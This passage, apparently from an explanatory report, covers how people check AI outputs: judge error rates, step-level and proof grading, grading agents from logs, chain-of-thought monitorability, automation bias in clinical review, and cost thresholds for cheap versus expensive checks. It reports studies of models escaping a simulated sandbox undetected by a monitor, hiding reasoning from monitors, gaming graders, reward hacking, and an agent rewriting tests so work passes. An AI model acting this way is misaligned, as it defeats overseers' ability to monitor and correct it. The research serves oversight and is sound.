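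The share of outputs that a judge passes differs from the share that are correct, because the judge makes false accepts and false rejects. Testers who know how often it makes each mistake can correct for them, much as epidemiologists do when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let π be the share of outputs that are correct, a the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. The pass rate P is then:

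P = aπ + (1 − b)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives:

π = (P + b − 1)/(a + b − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of outputs, accepts 95% of correct ones and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Then the share of outputs that are correct is π = 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 769 are correct and the judge accepts 731 of them. It also accepts 69 of the 231 wrong ones, so about 9% of the outputs it passes are wrong. The pass rate is only three points above the true share because the 38 false rejects offset more than half of the false accepts. A pass rate can therefore be close to the true share even if the judge accepts many wrong outputs.

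The correction depends on accurate estimates of a and b. If testers gave the judge 50 outputs they knew to be wrong and it rejected 35, its true rejection rate could plausibly be between about 57% and 83%. The share of wrong outputs among those it passes could then be between 4% and 16%. The corrected estimate becomes less stable as a + b approaches 1. At exactly 1 the formula fails, because the judge accepts wrong outputs as often as correct ones.

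The labelled outputs must also resemble the new ones. If a new version of the summarising tool makes subtler mistakes, b will fall and the old correction will overstate the tool's quality. Judges can be lenient on one type of criterion and strict on another, so testers should estimate a and b separately for each type.

Small error rates on single criteria also compound. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of met criteria as unmet, and its errors are independent, a perfect summary has only a 36% chance of passing all 20 criteria. Its chance of passing three mandatory criteria is 86%.

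### What a grade means when no single answer is right

When two graders disagree, one may have overlooked something, which a second look can settle, or the criterion may be vague and need rewriting. But sometimes experts have different views of what is good, so there is no correct verdict for a judge to match. A majority vote hides this disagreement, because it gives the same label whether three doctors agree or split two to one, so it is better to keep the individual verdicts. For a criterion that affects safety, a hospital could then send a summary back if even one doctor objects.

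Experts can also compare an output with work that a professional has already done. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. Human evaluators compare each result with one from a paid professional, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index was released, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. This method does not need a single right answer, so it can be used for tasks like building design, where two acceptable designs can differ in almost every detail. However, the result depends on who judges and on how good the professional's work was.

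Experienced analysts could grade a draft of the intelligence assessment on whether it fairly describes both explanations for the troop movements and whether its stated confidence fits the evidence. But they might all give it high marks because they share a mistaken assumption about the neighbouring state's leaders.

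## Checking the process as well as the result

Suppose a language model calculates a dose for a teenager who weighs 80 kg, at 15 mg per kilogram, up to a maximum of 1,000 mg. Multiplying by weight gives 1,200 mg, so the right dose is the maximum. A model that ignored weight and always gave the maximum would also be right here, but it would give 1,000 mg to an 18 kg child, who should get 270 mg. The teenager's dose would pass a check, so a reviewer would have to look at how the model reached it to see the danger to other patients.

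Other results can't be checked in time. By the time anyone learns whether the neighbouring state's troop movements were an exercise, the government will have acted on the assessment. When an AI agent takes actions rather than only writing text, a good result can also hide harm done along the way. For example, the agent might book the right appointment after emailing the patient's record to the wrong clinic.

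A process check can examine four things:

| What reviewers examine | Example of a check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Does each line of the dose calculation follow? | Reasoning that the model never wrote down |
| Sources | Does the cited page support the claim? | Errors in the source itself |
| Logged actions | Which pages of the record did the tool open? | What the model made of those pages |
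| Internal activity | Are there signs that the model is gaming a test? | Whatever the reading tool fails to detect |

Reviewers can use logs to find omissions that they would miss by checking only the sentences in an output. If a patient's record has 300 pages and the log shows that the summarising tool opened 240, the summary may have missed a penicillin allergy recorded on one of the other 60. Tracing sources can also change how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Five reports of troops loading live ammunition are little better evidence than one if they all come from the same informant.

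### Grading reasoning step by step

In step-level grading, a program splits the model's written reasoning into steps, and a grader estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the question and the steps before it. The program then combines these scores and either accepts the work or returns it with the first doubtful step marked. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains three kinds of grader. One gives a single verdict on the final answer, another marks every step before giving its verdict, and the third also writes a reason before each mark. Writing the reasons takes more computation, but a reviewer can then dispute them.

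One way to combine the scores is to multiply them, as *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) does. A solution with 20 steps, each scored at 98%, gets 0.98²⁰, or 67%, and one with 40 such steps gets 45%. If the scores are accurate and the steps' errors are independent, the longer solution is less likely to be right. But if the grader never scores a step above 98%, even when the step is plainly correct, multiplying will reject correct solutions because they are long.

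*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) reports the best-known experiment on this method. The researchers trained graders on the same mathematics solutions, giving some a verdict on every step and others only a verdict on the whole solution. Each grader then chose the best of 500 attempts at each problem. Those trained on step verdicts chose better, however much training data they had. *TextualVerifier* (2025) gives their best result as 78.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

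The verdicts on whole solutions came in two versions, and the difference matters for the teenager's dose. One was based only on whether the final answer matched a key. The other came from a large step grader, which could mark a solution wrong even if its answer was right. Graders trained on the second version did noticeably better. Solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning seem to be misleading training examples. Lightman and colleagues left open which version makes the fairer comparison.

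Later work suggests that graders can learn something about steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a grader only for judging final answers correctly, but lets it reason about the steps first. Examining the steps carefully helps it earn the reward, so its judgement of steps improves. This argument holds only if the validity of the steps determines whether the answer is correct. In the teenager's case it doesn't, so a grader that rejected the dose because of the bad reasoning would lose its reward.

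A step grader is a trained model and can make mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained to score well with such graders can learn to exploit the graders' quirks without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore separates graders that predict whether a step is right from programs that check it. A program can recompute 18 × 15 without a grader, so it makes sense to use graders only for steps that no program can check.

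### Grading whole proofs

A mathematical proof written in ordinary language has no final answer to compare with a key, so a grader has to check the reasoning. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected attempted proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, had experts mark them and tested models as graders. They also built a system that repeatedly criticises and revises flawed proofs to make the flaws harder to spot. Their own grader tries and compares the possible marks. It scored 26.4% higher than the best earlier grader on a measure of agreement with the experts that penalises large differences more than small ones, and its grading error was 14% lower. These gains are relative, so the grader could still disagree with experts often.

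Graders can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. To guard against this, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses research papers with known errors and gives credit only when the grader correctly locates the error. A second model checks whether the locations match. Under the main rule, naming a proposition inside the faulty theorem is enough, while a stricter rule requires naming the theorem itself. The paper's method beat its baseline under both rules.

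*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs and checks them. Its developers first trained a verifier to find faults in proofs, then added a check on the verifier because it sometimes reported faults that did not exist. They rewarded the prover for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it. As the prover improved, its proofs became harder to check, so the developers used more computing instead of human labelers to label the difficult ones, then retrained the verifier. The method did well on competition problems. However, a misunderstanding shared by the prover, the verifier and the check on the verifier could go undetected in every round. Translating the proof into Lean would remove that risk for the reasoning, but the theorem itself could still be stated incorrectly.

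### Grading agents from logs

An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence, since it can omit a failed step or describe one that never happened. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, grade agents on 300 tasks, such as scheduling and financial compliance work, from records collected outside the agent's view. These are a trace of its actions, the logs of the services it used, and a snapshot of the files and other results it left behind. The score for a run is:

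score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness), where α + β = 1

Robustness is the share of failing tools that the agent later got to work. For 86 of the tasks, the researchers wrote 125 rules against particular actions. If the agent breaks any of these rules, its safety score drops to zero and so does its whole score, much like failing a mandatory criterion in a rubric.

Ye and colleagues compared this system with a model judge on more than 2,000 runs by five agents. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full system found (44%) and 15 of the 118 robustness problems (13%). It had a transcript of every action and the grading program's source code, and lacked only the service logs and the snapshots, although the researchers present its misses as a failure of grading that cannot see what the agent did. When they gave it the logs as well, it missed the same 12 violations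 and raised two false alarms. The full system did better because it ran its rules as programs, whereas the judge read them and sometimes explained a violation away.

So the experiment is better evidence for running fixed checks on logs than for giving a judge more to read. With only 27 violations, the judge's true miss rate could plausibly be from 28% to 63%. The comparison also counts only violations that the full system detected, so it would leave out harmful actions that no rule covered.

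Checking a single result also doesn't show whether an agent can succeed consistently. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 80.8% of the general tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 70.8% all three times. When the researchers made tools fail at random, the share of tasks that agents passed at least once hardly changed, while the share they passed every time fell by up to 24 percentage points.

### Checking a diagnosis against clinical guidelines

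Doctors have written guidelines on what evidence supports a diagnosis, though no list of forbidden actions can cover one. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) uses these guidelines to check an AI agent that takes a patient's history, orders tests and names a disease. The paper's system, GLEAN, retrieves guidelines for the disease the agent named. A model judge then scores how well each step fits them, between 0 and 1.

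GLEAN converts each rating s to log(s/(1 − s)), which is positive above 0.5 and negative below it, and adds up the results, giving later steps more weight. Suppose the history rates 0.8, the physical examination 0.3, the blood tests 0.7 and the scan 0.9. Without the extra weighting, adding the logs is the same as multiplying the odds: 4 × 3/7 × 7/3 × 9 = 36, or about 97% in favour of the diagnosis. Multiplying the ratings themselves would give only 15%. That would be reasonable for a proof, where one false step can ruin the conclusion, but in a diagnosis, an examination that doesn't fit is evidence against the disease, which a scan that strongly supports it can outweigh.

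The 97% is not yet a trustworthy probability, so GLEAN adjusts it using past cases whose correct diagnosis is known. If the result is still uncertain, it consults more guidelines and compares the diagnosis with the closest alternatives.

Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on three diseases, using hospital records from the MIMIC-IV dataset. In an early test on 5,000 partly completed diagnoses, the judge's ratings reliably separated correct diagnoses from wrong ones only when it had the guidelines. The full system scored a correct diagnosis higher than a wrong one more than 94% of the time. Using the scores to choose among several attempts at each case raised the agent's accuracy from 55.6% to 77.5%, which still left more than one diagnosis in five wrong.

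GLEAN may also miss cases where an agent settles on a diagnosis too early. It starts from guidelines for the disease the agent named, so an agent that ordered only the tests for that disease could appear to have followed the guidelines well. The comparison with rival diagnoses would help, but GLEAN makes it only for cases it already rates as uncertain.

### Whether written reasoning shows how the model got its answer

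A model could copy a dose from somewhere and then write a sound calculation that leads to it. A tester can check for this by changing something the reasoning relies on. If the model writes "18 kg × 15 mg = 270 mg", the tester can change the weight in the record to 20 kg, and the dose should become 300 mg. If the model still gives 270 mg, the calculation probably did not produce the answer. This test is easy for doses but harder for an intelligence assessment, where nobody knows exactly how much the conclusion should change if one report is withdrawn.

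The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies this problem as monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

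One reason is that models now need to write down less of their reasoning. 韩 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For models tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do when instructed, not how often written reasoning is misleading in ordinary use.

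In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' lack of control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By November the company was less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training improves models' ability to reason without written steps, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase their control over what the steps contain. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

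Watching actions instead is only a partial solution. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. According to 韩, this was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. About 16% of all runs therefore ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

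Researchers can also try to read a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to put these numbers into words and another to reconstruct the numbers from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found signs that the model was treating a situation as a test, even though it didn't write this in its output. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes simpler detectors for one internal signal that accompanies attempts to game a score instead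 of doing the task.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that one reason for Anthropic to invest in such tools is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and Lindsey writes that such changes make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy the tools. The tools may not help much with honest mistakes, though. A model that misreads a child's weight is not hiding anything, so there may be no unusual signal to find.

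### When a process check is worth its cost

A process check adds information only if it could change someone's mind after the result check. If software has already recomputed a dose from the correct weight, reading the model's working adds no information about that dose. Similarly, if Lean has accepted a proof and the theorem is stated correctly, no one needs to know how the model found the proof.

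When pricing checks, it is easy to overlook that they may catch the same errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a result check catches 15 of them. A process check that costs $5 per output catches 16, but the result check already caught 14 of those. The process check therefore adds two errors for $5,000, or $2,500 per error. Crediting it with all 16 would put the cost at about $313 per error.

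Checking the process can be well worth the effort when checking the result would miss the failure. If a coding agent rewrote the tests to make its program pass, the results would look successful, but the log would show the change. Checking the log also takes little enough effort to do for every output, whereas it may be enough to read the reasoning for the first few dozen cases of a new system. If nobody can undo an action, the check has to run before the action is taken.

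For the intelligence assessment, examining the process is most of what anyone can do in time. It is harder to say how much confidence should rise when that examination finds no problems. GLEAN could turn its ratings into probabilities because the correct diagnoses were known for past patients, but analysts have few comparable cases in which they later learned what a foreign government had intended.

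## Human review before release

A doctor reviewing an AI summary of a patient's record may know things that aren't in the record, such as a reaction to penicillin that the patient mentioned this morning. The doctor can also withhold the summary, and is accountable for errors in it if it is released. No program or model judge provides this knowledge, authority or accountability. But a doctor's approval doesn't come with a known error rate. If a doctor approves 1,000 summaries and rejects none, nobody can tell from the approvals alone whether all the summaries were good or the doctor missed the bad ones.

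The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. A reviewer may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Some people instead show algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice because it came from a machine. How often reviewers make these mistakes depends partly on when they see the AI's answer and how long they have to consider it.

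### Judging first, then seeing the AI's answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw the response of CORA, an AI system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

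The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) where they were right and CORA was wrong. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the errors that seemed supported may simply have been harder to spot. But a reviewer who checks only whether a source seems to agree may become more confident in a wrong answer.

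The study's counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians would have done better by accepting every answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues with a similar result. AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself.

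These results probably understate what reviewers add in practice. Most of the evidence comes from simulated exam cases, as Medical Economics notes in reporting the argument that AI may come to outperform doctors who work with it. In these cases, the physician knows nothing about the patient that the AI doesn't.

Judging first also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's answer, so a hospital can count how many answers the AI improved and how many it made worse. Reviewers' own impressions are a poor substitute for this record. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, and they did not seem to distinguish good influence from bad. However, judging first requires the reviewer to do the whole task,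 which removes most of the time saved by using AI.

### Starting from the AI's draft

People who use AI to save time usually edit its draft. An editor can easily correct a sentence that looks wrong, but would have to search the record to find an omission. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides checking a medical answer into three steps. The physician confirms that the sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, then judges whether the AI interpreted them correctly, and then decides whether the conclusion follows and suits this patient. Following a citation is easy, but the last step can take as much work as reaching a conclusion independently.

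*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, cited by Ashoo, describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each had 20 hours of training in AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their leading diagnosis was correct 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. Because the recommendations differed on only three cases, the drop on those cases was probably about twice the average drop.

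Every participant in the trial had received the training, so the trial cannot show what effect it had, although Ashoo reads it as showing that training made no difference. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below it.

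The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. None of these experiments asked people to edit a written draft, so they are only indirect evidence about that kind of review.

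### Approving under time pressure

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to examine each aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice that could be right or wrong, and they could change their answer. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

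Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much. However, their measure of switching combines switches made after good advice with those made after bad advice. Participants had also identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly on average, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This time the researchers separated right advice from wrong, and used only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for civilians.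 Military education may explain some of the difference, but the cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because the number of trials is about what the design would produce if people who already agreed with the advice were included. Participants also gave their own answer first, whereas someone who only has to press "approve" has no earlier answer to defend and might accept more errors.

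In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts used AI advice to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement 38 times (7%), and good advice led them to correct a wrong one 29 times. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make the errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the experts' chance of accepting a wrong suggestion was higher than 7%.

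People have died both when operators rejected a correct automated output and when they deferred to automation too readily. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Horowitz and Kahn write that Patriot missile crews' habit of deferring to automated settings contributed, along with technical failures, to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people.

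### Rare errors, high volume and fluent text

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attributes much of the problem to people monitoring automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and novices are susceptible, even when they work in teams. The review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but the West Point results give some reason to hope that they can reduce it.

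Reviewers may also become less careful as a system improves. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the Pakistani trial, half of the altered group's recommendations were wrong. A doctor who sees one bad summary in 200 may well catch a smaller share of errors than those physicians did.

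Volume also limits review. A doctor who must approve 200 summaries in an eight-hour day has 2 minutes 24 seconds for each. If tracing the drugs and allergies back to the record takes ten minutes, the doctor can do it for only 48. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and those are often the outputs that most need review.

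Fluent, confident writing likely makes all this worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. The closest evidence is probably CORA's citations.

### Do explanations help?

An explanation can make an AI's mistake more convincing to the reviewer who is supposed to catch it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with judging beer reviews, judging book reviews and answering law-school admission questions, with about 100 people in each condition. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Adding explanations produced no significant gain on any of the tasks, even when a person had written them. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

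The researchers also tried showing people the argument for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report a more favourable 2026 result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The ranges below cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

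| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Gain over no AI | Followed wrong diagnoses | Followed correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% | 91–94% |

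Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage of showing the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where every version of GPT-4's output was equally right or wrong. The result for lists of alternative diagnoses is clearer. Radiologists who saw a list were the most likely to follow a wrong first suggestion.

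In two other randomised studies, explanations did little to protect users from AI errors. Jabbour and colleagues, as summarised in *AI Consilium*, found that biased AI advice still made clinicians less accurate when it came with visual explanations. In a study of 111 medical students, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations reduced accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant benefit.

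### Warnings, planted errors and second readers

A warning about a particular output may work better than an explanation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on scores from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings may have directed the physicians' attention, but they also gave a second opinion on every case, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

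Hospitals can also plant errors in routine work to measure how many their reviewers catch. If a doctor catches about 70%, estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 80 known errors. If one summary in 200 contains an error, a hospital would need 16,000 summaries to collect that many, and someone other than the doctor would have to find them all. Planting an error in one of every 50 summaries would produce 80 after 4,000 summaries. The hospital must remove each planted error before release, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that planted errors resemble real ones. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends using deliberately wrong advice to train clinicians, along with an independent first assessment, but does not test whether either makes them more vigilant.

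A second reader helps less when both readers tend to miss the same errors. If two doctors each catch 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%. But suppose each doctor catches 95% of the easy errors and 45% of the hard ones, and half of the errors are hard. Each doctor still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only about 85%. A second reader who can see that the first has approved the output will probably catch fewer still.

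The case for limiting reviewers' workload rests mainly on research on attention and the time a proper check takes. These trials did not compare light and heavy caseloads.

### Responsibility and blame

Ashoo quotes a 2024 policy of the US Federation of State Medical Boards that calls the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Some rules on medicine and weapons require a responsible person, and there are good reasons to do so. An injured patient needs someone with a duty to explain what happened and put it right. A reviewer may also recognise an unusual case that the system's developers never considered.

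A reviewer can also stop a system, which is valuable even if they miss most errors. Suppose an outdated dose limit is producing repeated overdoses, and a pharmacist has a 30% chance of noticing each one. The pharmacist has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of noticing at least one of the first five, and can then stop the system to prevent the rest.

A human reviewer without the means to find errors may serve mainly to take the blame. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop* that relying on clinicians to catch AI errors shifts responsibility from developers to doctors. In their example, a doctor judges a thyroid nodule harmless, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the tool's result could lead to unnecessary treatment. A doctor who overrides it has to reassure the patient and document why there was no biopsy, and the patient may come to harm if the tool was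 right. The doctor therefore has a reason to go along with the tool even when their own judgement is better.

This is a strong argument against relying on review as the only safeguard, but not against giving someone the power to stop a release. Reviewers can use that power only if they have enough time, access to the sources and freedom to say no without penalty. The organisation mostly controls those conditions. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about armed forces, that errors stem from decisions higher up when procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Likewise, a hospital that gives its doctors two minutes to check each summary should share responsibility for the errors they miss in that time.

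## Combining cheap and expensive checks

A doctor who takes ten minutes to trace the drugs and allergies in a summary can check only 48 of the day's 200 summaries, so the hospital needs a way to choose which 48. A model judge could score all 200 at little cost. The hospital could release the summaries with high scores, have the tool redo those with low scores, and give the doctor the ones in between.

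### Where to put the two thresholds

This rule goes back to research on machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out that such a machine should leave a character to a person when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds the cost of handing over divided by the cost of an error. Engineers call this the reject option, where "reject" means handing the character over, not marking it as wrong.

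The same reasoning gives two thresholds for checking an output. Let w be the probability that the output is correct, according to the cheap check. As before, a released error costs L, a false reject costs r and the expensive check costs c. If the expensive check is always right, the average costs are L(1 − w) for accepting the output, rw for rejecting it and c for sending it to the expensive check. Choosing the cheapest option at each score means:

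accept if w > 1 − c/L, reject if w < c/r, and otherwise use the expensive check

With c = $10, L = $200 and r = $50, the hospital should accept summaries that score above 0.95 and reject those below 0.2. At a score of 0.8, accepting and rejecting would each cost $40 on average, so it is worth paying $10 for the doctor to read the summary. At any other score, one of the two options costs less than $40, so a check that cost more than $40 would never be worth using. If a released error cost $50,000, the upper threshold would rise to 0.9998, and the doctor would have to read nearly everything that the judge did not reject.

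*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that no other rule based on the score alone has a lower average cost, provided the score is calibrated. For a cheap check to be useful, its scores also have to be sharp, meaning that many of them are close to 0 or 1. If 90% of summaries are correct, a judge that gives every summary 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but in the example above it would send all of them to the doctor.

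### Adjusting the thresholds as results come in

Real scores are seldom calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that doesn't need them to be. Its user sets a target α for the share of wrong outputs that it accepts and a target β for the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The algorithm then moves its thresholds whenever the expensive check returns a verdict. If the output was wrong, the accept threshold changes by:

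η(a − α)/q

Here a is 1 if the score was above the threshold and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and q is the probability that the algorithm would send an output with that score to the expensive check. Correct outputs move the reject threshold in a similar way.

Outputs in the middle always go to the expensive check, so their q is 1. The algorithm must also send a random sample of the outputs it would otherwise accept. Without this sample, nobody would learn which accepted outputs were wrong, so a cheap check that gave nearly everything a high score would never be corrected. Suppose α is 5%, η is 0.01 and the sample is one in ten. An error found among the accepted outputs raises the threshold by 0.095, because it stands for about ten such errors. A wrong output in the middle lowers the threshold by 0.0005. These movements balance when 5% of wrong outputs score above the threshold.

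Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay within a margin of their targets, whatever outputs arrive and however poor the cheap check is, but the margin can be large. With a step size of 0.05, random checks on one in ten outputs and 95% confidence, the share of wrong outputs that are accepted can exceed its target by up to 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong outputs, and by up to three points after about 100,000.

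The rates came much closer to their targets in the experiments. With both targets at 5%, the rates ended between 4.3% and 5.4%, although the researchers used different step sizes and starting thresholds for different tasks. One task was to fill in small sudoku grids one digit at a time. GPT-4o-mini proposed the digits, another language model scored them, and a program that knew the solution was the expensive check.

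| Sudoku method | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Two thresholds, 1% targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Two thresholds, 10% targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% targets, the algorithm used 46% fewer expensive checks and solved almost as many puzzles. It saved less on the hardest mathematics problems, where the cheap check's scores were less sharp. On those problems, it reached 60% accuracy using 2 expensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy using 2.8.

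In both tasks, the expensive check had access to the right answers, but a doctor reviewing a summary does not. The guarantee also holds only on average across all outputs. If 50 of 1,000 wrong summaries omit an allergy, the algorithm could accept all 50, catch the other 950 and still meet a 5% target.

### Choosing among several cheap checks

A cheap check that works well on easy problems may be overconfident on hard ones. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, extended the algorithm in October to choose among several cheap checks. Each cheap check has its own pair of thresholds. The algorithm adjusts these by the same formula, but only when it has chosen that check and the expensive check has returned a result. The score combines the cheap check's rating with the share of the model's other attempts that gave the same answer.

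The algorithm picks a check at random, but is less likely to pick one that costs more or whose past scores have been further from the expensive check's results. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that, over a long run, the algorithm does nearly as well on average as the best single check chosen with hindsight.

They tested it with two small language models as cheap checks, setting their costs at 0.1 and 0.2 times that of an expensive check. The baselines used one of these models throughout, with Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm.

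| Task | Accuracy, better single check | Accuracy, choosing | Cost, cheaper single check | Cost, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
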